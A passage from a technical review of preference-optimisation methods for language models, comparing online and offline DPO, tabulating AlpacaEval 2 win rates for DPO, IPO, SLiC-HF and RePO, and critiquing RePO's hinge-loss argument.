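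When training draws new responses from the current policy, responses that gain probability soon appear in new comparisons. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that lowering the DPO loss is not guaranteed to raise expected reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses and picked the best checkpoint by a reward model's scores on held-out prompts. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, its win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, and to 83.1% when they drew new responses at every step. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, and to 58.7% with new responses at every step. With checkpoints chosen this way, offline training improved the model, but by much less than training on new responses.

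### Logistic and squared losses on larger models

Tests on models about ten times larger than the one in the summarisation experiment do not consistently favour the squared loss. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately and reported its best result. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF | RePO |
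|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| The same, with a better ranking model for the data | 24.0 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 33.9 | 57.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.3 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 48.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 73.6 |

DPO beat IPO on three of the four rows, by 4 to 8 points. In Yan and colleagues' tests with the 33-billion-parameter model, the two were nearly equal on mathematics, with 29.9% and 30.0% of answers earning full marks, and DPO was better at writing poems. IPO beat DPO on exam questions in Gopalan and colleagues' tests.

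These results are consistent with the collapse in the summarisation experiment, because tuning selects settings at which DPO has not yet collapsed, and the two losses have nearly the same shape while margins are small. The curvature argument is about training that continues to large margins. It implies that the squared loss is safer over long runs, but not that its best checkpoint is better.

RePO, proposed by Wu and colleagues, also supports the case for bounded losses, using a different loss. It uses the hinge loss max(0, γ − M), where M is SimPO's length-normalised margin, so pairs beyond the target γ stop contributing. Unlike the squared loss, the hinge never pushes a large margin back down. In one run, 48% of pairs were past the target at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge, while keeping µ = π_ref, raised the win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama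 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They show that max(0, −v) is, up to scale, the closest convex function below the count of misranked pairs, and conclude that minimising one minimises the other. That conclusion fails when judges disagree. At η = 0.75, the expected value of max(0, −v) is lowest at v = 0, where the policy expresses no preference. A positive target γ avoids this, but its value mattered a great deal in practice. As they raised γ from 0 to 1, the average margin grew steadily, while the win rate first rose and then fell.
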